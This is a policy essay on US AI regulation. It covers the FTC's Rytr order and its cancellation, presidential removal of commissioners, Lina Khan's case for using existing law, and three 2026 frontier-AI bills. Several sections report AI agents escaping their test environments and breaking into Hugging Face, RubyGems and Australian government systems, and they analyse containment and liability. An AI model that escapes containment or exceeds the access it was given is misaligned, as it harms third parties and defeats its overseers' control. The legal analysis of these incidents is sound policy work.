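The dissenters were right about the missing evidence. With thousands of drafts to look for, the FTC should have been able to find some online before it accused Rytr of filling the market with fake reviews. But Holyoak's example of a careful dog owner does not explain 83,000 reviews of moving companies, and she conceded in a footnote that some of the high-volume examples seemed likely to be fake if anyone used them. The consumer group Truth in Advertising (2024) defended the case partly because the tool did not require users to say anything about their experience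 with a product. The FTC could have filed a narrower complaint that charged Rytr with ignoring the heaviest users in its own records and asked for a limit on volume. That would have come closer to meeting Ferguson's test, and the FTC would not have had to prove that the tool was useless to honest people.

The majority approved the final order on December 16, 2024. The order barred Rytr from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose, and required it to file compliance reports. Rytr did not have to pay anything and had already withdrawn the feature, so it had little reason to spend money fighting the case, and no court examined the theory. Holyoak had objected to such settlements, writing that the FTC should not use them to advance claims that a court was unlikely to accept.

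### The reversal

Khan left in January 2025, and President Trump made Ferguson chairman. In July, in America's AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review investigations begun under the previous administration and make sure they did not rest on theories that "unduly burden AI innovation." It also told the agency to review its final orders and seek to change or cancel any that imposed such a burden. Rytr's was the first order canceled under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. Ferguson and Mark Meador voted 2–0 to cancel it on December 22, 2025. They were then the only members of the five-seat commission (Broadband Breakfast, *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr*, 2025).

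The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* largely adopts the two dissents. The commissioners concluded that the complaint had never described a violation of Section 5, so the order protected nobody and could only burden innovation. They listed three situations in which a supplier may be liable for deception by its customers:

- it provides deceptive marketing material that sellers then use on consumers;
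- its product is inherently deceptive;
- it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law.

Under this reading, a company that sold voice-cloning software to people it knew were scammers would still be liable. Foreseeable misuse alone, which FTC staff had stressed in their March 2023 post, would not be enough to make a company liable.

Neither Section 5 nor the facts about Rytr changed between the two votes, but the 2024 majority had left, and the dissenters' reading became the agency's. This is a serious drawback of relying on a broad statute. An agency can use a term such as "unfair" to respond to a new technology without waiting for Congress, but the next commission can withdraw that response just as easily. A court judgment against Rytr would have been harder to undo, and one in its favor would have clarified the law for other developers. No court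 ruled either way, because Rytr agreed first to the order and then to its cancellation. A start-up that offers a similar tool therefore has little to fear from the present commissioners but has no ruling to protect it from future ones.

The reversal did not extend to the deception cases. Ferguson had supported the action against DoNotPay in 2024, and the order that released Rytr cites that action as an example of the cases the FTC will continue to bring.

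### Companion chatbots and the case nobody brought

The FTC under Ferguson also used its investigative powers, opening a Section 6(b) study in September 2025 of companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or confidant. Parents had by then sued Character.AI and OpenAI over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in their chatbots. The FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they tested and monitored the effects of these products on children, how they made money from users' attention, and what they told parents. Khan had left eight months earlier, but the study fits her approach. By the end of 2025 the FTC had published no findings from it.

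The record to that point supports part of what Khan promised. Under commissioners of both parties, the FTC obtained orders against companies that lied about what their AI could do. It also obtained an order against a company that deployed AI carelessly. Most of these were settlements that the companies accepted, so they are limited evidence of what judges would uphold.

No commission had tried to bring a case over a frontier model's dangerous capabilities. (The investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI that began in 2026 is a separate matter.) Such a case might have to prove likely injury before anyone had misused the model, and the reasoning in the Rytr reversal makes that harder to prove. Ferguson and Meador wanted facts connecting the tool to actual or likely injury. They also gave weight to the benefits of new tools in general, which would favor a general-purpose model even more than it favored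 Rytr. The 2024 majority might have been more receptive, but it never had to decide how likely a catastrophe must be before releasing a model counts as unfair.

### Section 5 against state AI laws

An executive order of December 11, 2025 gave the FTC 90 days to explain when the ban on deception preempts, or overrides, state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the order singled out a Colorado AI law, which the state has since revised. The FTC published a proposal on July 1, 2026, almost four months late. Moriarty's *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) says the proposal came out just hours before a holiday weekend.

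The FTC argues that AI companies have led people to believe that their systems try to give accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers its system toward some other goal deceives them. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* lists the FTC's examples, which include adjusting factual answers to fit an ideology and building in "equity" goals without telling users. Obeying a state law would be no defense. The FTC also reasons that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers conflicts with Section 5 and is probably preempted.

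The last step is the weakest, because the FTC accepts in its own summary of the *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) that a company may be able to avoid deception by truthfully describing its model's aims. If a company can follow the state law and tell its users so, the law does not force it to deceive them, and there is little conflict with Section 5. The privacy group EPIC (2026) rejected as false the suggestion that complying with state AI laws may violate Section 5.

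The digital-rights group EFF (2026) urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal. It argued that the FTC would be judging which AI outputs are accurate enough, in violation of the First Amendment, and that Section 5 doesn't let it override state laws that Congress has left in place. Ferguson had made a similar argument about speech in his Rytr dissent, where he also wrote that "Congress has not given us the power to regulate AI." The FTC under Ferguson had since read Section 5 more narrowly to free one AI company from an order, but was now proposing to read it broadly enough to override state laws. Comments closed on July 31, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version.

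### The president's power over commissioners

The commission made these changes more easily because it had lost its Democratic members. Trump fired Slaughter and Bedoya in March 2025, telling them their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities," according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*. The FTC Act allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court had upheld that limit in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. Both commissioners sued, though Bedoya later withdrew to look for other work.

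According to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*, a district court applied the 1935 precedent and ordered Slaughter's reinstatement, but the Supreme Court put that order on hold, took the case before the appeals court had ruled, and reversed. The Court ruled 6–3 on June 29, 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). It overruled *Humphrey's Executor* and held the limits on removal unconstitutional, as Venable's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026) explains.

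By law, no more than three of the five commissioners may belong to the same party, so the FTC used to have minority-party commissioners who could see the evidence and object publicly. Two of them made the strongest criticism of the Rytr case in 2024. When the FTC reversed itself a year later, it had no minority-party commissioners left to dissent.

The ruling weakens the approach of regulating AI under existing law, because a president who dislikes an FTC case against an AI company can now remove the commissioners who bring it. The ruling would probably also apply to a new licensing commission. Congress could still write detailed standards into a licensing statute, and a president could not change those standards by replacing the people who enforce them.

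## Existing law and licensing in the dispute of 2026

According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. By late August, LawAI noted, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had also announced serious failures to contain AI agents. The incidents revived the question of whether governments needed new powers over AI or only had to use their existing ones.

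### Khan's restatement

On September 13, Khan posted on X that law enforcers can already charge companies and their CEOs for releasing "dangerous, unvetted, or defective products," as Wright reported in *A Reminder From Lina Khan* (2026). She urged people not to let talk of new legal regimes distract them from existing laws.

The post also applied competition law to the race among AI developers. Khan wrote that the ban on unfair methods of competition could apply to a developer that behaves dangerously while knowing that its rivals may feel compelled to do the same. She quoted *FTC v. R. F. Keppel & Bro.* (1934), a Supreme Court case about penny candy. Keppel hid a coin in the wrappers of a few pieces, so children bought the candy partly as a gamble. The Court let the FTC ban the scheme, although it was neither a fraud nor a monopoly, because competitors lost business unless they stooped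 to "a practice which they are under a powerful moral compulsion not to adopt."

AI executives have described a similar problem. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the industry should slow down and suggested letting the largest companies coordinate, according to *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026). A developer that wants to be careful but fears losing to a careless one is like the candy makers who refused to copy Keppel. If the FTC ordered the careless company to stop, the others would not need permission to coordinate.

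Courts have since read the power more cautiously. In *E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. FTC* (1984), a federal appeals court threw out an order against makers of a gasoline additive because the FTC had shown neither an anticompetitive purpose nor the lack of an independent business reason. A developer that trains models quickly has an obvious business reason for doing so. Khan's theory therefore looks more promising against a specific unsafe practice, such as testing hacking agents on a poorly isolated network, than against speed in general.

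Khan also published *There Are Plenty of Laws on the Books to Check the A.I. Giants*, an op-ed that she discussed with NPR on October 1, according to Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers (2026), in *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI*. Three days later she listed some of those laws on television. The list in ABC News' *'This Week' Transcript 10-4-26* (2026) includes consumer protection, as in 2023, and adds several bodies of law that the FTC does not enforce:

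- product liability, which makes sellers pay for injuries from defective products, often without proof of carelessness;
- tort law more broadly, which includes negligence;
- laws against breaking into computers;
- public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with rights the whole public shares, and which states and cities have used against opioid companies with mixed results.

The additions matter because injured people, states and cities can bring many of these claims themselves. Khan's 2023 argument depended heavily on an agency whose leadership has since changed. In an interview with the economist Paul Krugman that summer, she had called it "incredibly important" for cities and states to fill the gap in legal accountability.

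On television, Khan was more careful about executives' liability than she had been in her post. George Stephanopoulos pointed out that AI leaders do not intend their agents to go rogue, and asked whether those leaders could still be liable. Khan replied that private cases were already raising the question, and that a pattern of dangerous behavior without adequate guardrails "starts to raise very serious questions." Under the FTC Act, courts can issue orders against an executive who took part in an unlawful practice or had authority to control it, but someone must first prove that the practice was unlawful.

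In the same interview, Khan said that "Congress needs to legislate," according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). She cited the country's history of governing railroads, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power. A drug company needs federal approval before it sells a new drug, and a nuclear plant needs a license before it operates. Khan did not endorse a licensing regime or a particular bill, but her examples suggest that she does not consider existing law sufficient.

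### Applying existing law to the Hugging Face intrusion

If the FTC charged OpenAI with an unfair practice over the July intrusion, it would first have to show substantial injury to consumers. Hugging Face is a business, and OpenAI was not selling it anything in the test. The FTC has sometimes treated small businesses as consumers, but the developers who keep their work on Hugging Face would more naturally count as the injured consumers. If the agents read or altered their files, the FTC could point to a direct injury. If the agents reached only internal systems, the loss might be mostly Hugging Face's repair bill, and it is unsettled whether that would count.

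The other two parts of the unfairness test look easier to meet. Hugging Face's users had no warning of the experiment and could not have avoided it, although OpenAI might argue that Hugging Face should have secured its servers better. Cybersecurity tests benefit the public by revealing what a model can do before release, and OpenAI could cite that benefit in its defense. But the FTC would be challenging the weak containment, so it would need to weigh only what OpenAI gained by not isolating the test more thoroughly.

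Khan said on ABC that the FTC's cases against companies with inadequate cybersecurity offered a ready analogy. A federal appeals court accepted the theory behind such cases in *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), after hackers stole hotel guests' payment details. But that case involved a company's failure to protect its own customers' data. OpenAI failed to keep its software from intruding on someone else, so the FTC would be asking a court to extend the precedent to people who had no dealings with the defendant.

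Even if the FTC won, it would collect little money, because Section 5 carries no penalty for a first violation. A court or the commission could order OpenAI to cut test systems off from the internet, log what its agents do and submit to outside audits. The order would have to be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court struck down an order requiring a medical laboratory to maintain reasonable data security, because it did not specify what the company had to do. Writing a specific order for frontier AI would require the technical expertise that supporters of a new agency say the government lacks.

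Negligence would let Hugging Face sue without the FTC. It would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused a loss. American courts sometimes judge reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. To take invented numbers, if better isolation costs $200,000 and prevents a 2 percent chance of a $20 million loss, the expected loss is $400,000 and leaving out the precaution is careless.

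OpenAI's lack of intent would not be a defense, because negligence depends on foreseeable risk. Hugging Face would not need to show that OpenAI foresaw the exact route its agents took. The evaluation was meant to measure cybersecurity skills, so a break-in was the kind of harm an escape might cause. It is harder to judge how likely an escape seemed. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Wimbish and Dayen cite, OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software service, two months earlier. If OpenAI knew about that attack before July, it would struggle to call the second one a surprise. Khan said on October 4 that reporting suggested the companies had been "very much on notice," and she wanted investigations to establish the facts.

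The duty of care is less certain. Courts readily impose one for bodily injury and property damage but often refuse for purely financial losses, and they could disagree about which category covers a compromised server. The main federal computer-crime statute covers people who *intentionally* access a computer without authorization, and OpenAI could argue that no person at the company intended the intrusion. It is an open question whether an AI agent's goal can substitute for human intent.

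If Hugging Face won a suit against OpenAI, a court could award it the cost of investigating and repairing the breach, and perhaps punitive damages if OpenAI had been reckless. The award would mostly reflect what the agents did in this breach. A nearly harmless intrusion by a very dangerous system might cost its developer less than a long outage caused by one that posed little danger, so damages are a poor measure of how close a company came to disaster. Hugging Face might also decide not to sue a large AI company.

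### Investigations and lawsuits

CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported in October that the FTC had confirmed subpoenaing both companies in an investigation of possible consumer-protection violations. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received such demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

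Khan had dismissed the investigation on October 4, before most of this was public. She told ABC News to take it "with a huge grain of salt" and guessed that the administration might be using it to keep political leverage over the companies. She found it hard to believe that executives who dined at the White House would receive a credible subpoena the next morning. The demands for testimony suggest a more serious inquiry than she expected, but it may still not produce a case. Khan's own investigation of OpenAI had produced none by the time she left. Her worry about the president's influence has a firm legal basis now that the Supreme Court has let him remove commissioners at will.

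In the week before Khan's interview, AI leaders signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. President Trump called it "morally" binding, ABC News reported. Khan called self-regulation by large technology companies a proven failure. The accord could still help an enforcer, because a company that publicly promises a safeguard and doesn't provide it may have deceived its customers. The FTC has brought many such cases over broken privacy promises.

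Private groups sued AI companies without waiting for the FTC. By early October, an AI safety group had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. On November 12, nonprofits including Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

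Public Citizen and its allies are using existing law to seek a court-ordered halt, which is more drastic than most licensing proposals because a license gives a developer a way to proceed. An early obstacle is that California's unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. If the suit gets past that, a judge would have to decide which models are too dangerous to build, without a statutory standard or a staff of scientists. The suit might force the companies to hand over documents even if no court orders a halt.

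### Three bills in Congress

Congress had been moving toward new legislation since the summer. On July 23, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the original FRONTIER Act, with Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts among its cosponsors. It would have required independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors also wanted to replace varying state rules with uniform national standards. A Senate draft in September went further, proposing a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, though it too would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

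Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of the three leading proposals in early December still offered industry the concession of preempting stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
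|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organizations | Government evaluators placed inside the companies | Independent organizations |
| Control over release | The developer needs approval first | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them | The government can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards |

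Schiff introduced MONITOR on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It is the closest of the three bills to what Altman requested in 2023, because developers would need permission to release an advanced model. FRONTIER would let a model go on sale unless the government stepped in. An overworked regulator would therefore delay releases under MONITOR and miss dangers under FRONTIER. Schiff had already written in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress failed on social media by leaving companies to regulate themselves. Khan draws on the same history but puts more of the blame on officials who did not enforce the law.

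The SAFE sponsors published an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), followed by a discussion draft. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three. It would have the government test models before companies use them internally, as well as before release. The testing before internal use matters because the Hugging Face intrusion came from a model under internal evaluation, so requiring approval before release would not by itself have prevented it.

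The draft also addresses some uncertainty in negligence law by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Another provision, on AI systems that do AI research, would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. No statute that Khan has cited gives anyone such a power in advance.

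SAFE also has weaknesses. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call "a very, very long wait." Government evaluators can also make mistakes. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, was among the organizations whose agents got loose in the summer. And because the president can fire the Commerce Secretary at will, a president could influence decisions about individual models under any of the three bills.

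### Existing law or a new agency

Some opponents of new legislation distrust the companies more than they distrust regulators. In the left-leaning magazine The American Prospect, Wimbish and Dayen asked why anyone should panic when "you could just use existing laws." They saw the proposed coordination among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the beginning of a cartel, and suggested that the companies' heavy spending might explain their interest in slowing down. According to Wright, Alvaro Bedoya, Khan's former colleague at the FTC, took a similar view and pointed to the threat open models pose to the companies' business. Hanley and Rao also opposed an antitrust exemption in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Washington Monthly, 2026).

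The companies' financial motive is a good reason to refuse the exemption, which would help them whether or not their warnings are sincere. It is a weaker reason to doubt the danger, because the intrusions happened and some of the victims were outside the industry. According to ABC News, OpenAI disclosed in the fall that its agents had broken into two Australian government agencies.

The law professor Zephyr Teachout made a fuller case for existing law in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She argued that the industry's requests for a moratorium on state enforcement, an agency that regulates only AI, and immunity from antitrust law all aimed to free the companies from rules that apply to everyone else. She traced the industry's expectation of special treatment to Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from many lawsuits over what their users post.

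Teachout thinks ordinary liability can prevent disasters because investors avoid products that might bring ruinous lawsuits. Securities law requires a company to disclose material risks before it sells shares to the public. If a company admits that its product might destroy civilization, she reasons, investors will stay away and the company will not build the product. She also cites cars, which liability made safer, and drugs, where lawsuits forced manufacturers to disclose risks that regulators had missed.

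Her historical examples involve many separate injuries, which let courts and companies learn from one case before the next, so they are less helpful for a single catastrophe. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so once the possible damage exceeds its value, its investors lose no more from a worse outcome. The prediction about investors is also doubtful, because AI companies had already raised enormous sums privately while their leaders warned of extinction.

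Teachout's argument about enforcement is more persuasive. If one federal agency controls AI policy and the industry captures it, nobody is left to act. State attorneys general, private plaintiffs and whistleblowers are harder to capture all at once. She also wants Congress to strengthen private lawsuits and whistleblower protection, and to add safety laws to the existing ones.

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that the government has relied on old statutes for too long. They borrow the idea of technical debt from programming, where quick fixes that nobody goes back to repair cause more and more trouble. Regulatory debt, they say, builds up when the government regulates new technologies with laws written for other purposes and industries. In an interview in the Roosevelt Institute's *The Race to Regulate New Tech*, Ramzanali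 said Congress should have passed a privacy law at least a decade ago and updated antitrust law years ago.

The government has some power to stop a model under existing law. In June 2026, the Commerce Department cited national security and used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. The government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. It had acted quickly and without new legislation, but under rules designed for foreign trade, and Ramzanali and Lenhart cite legal scholars who find such presidential regulation less transparent and less stable than statutes. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. The choice in late 2026 is therefore partly whether approval should rest on a statute or on pressure from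 the White House.

Ramzanali and Lenhart also reject the industry's preferred substitute, a self-regulatory body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the idea in the summer, and Altman praised it. But FINRA enforces securities laws that Congress passed, and a federal agency supervises its work. An AI version would have no comparable body of law to enforce and no agency supervising it.

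They want Congress to create an expert agency that requires safety tests and transparency, promotes competition and protects personal data. They write that rules for a few frontier developers may be necessary but would not cover the cloud services, app stores and data brokers on which AI depends. They share Khan's concern about the market for AI inputs but propose a different remedy. Tom Wheeler has moved toward a similar position. In *Too little, too late*, he and Baer argue that antitrust enforcement after the fact cannot keep pace with technology markets.

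Teachout and the supporters of a new agency both want new safety laws, and neither side trusts the industry to police itself, but they differ over how much authority to give one federal body. An expert agency could write the detailed containment rules that a court would struggle to devise after the Hugging Face intrusion, but it would also give the industry a single regulator to capture. Because the three December bills leave stronger state laws in place, a state could still enforce its own rules if the federal regulator failed to act.
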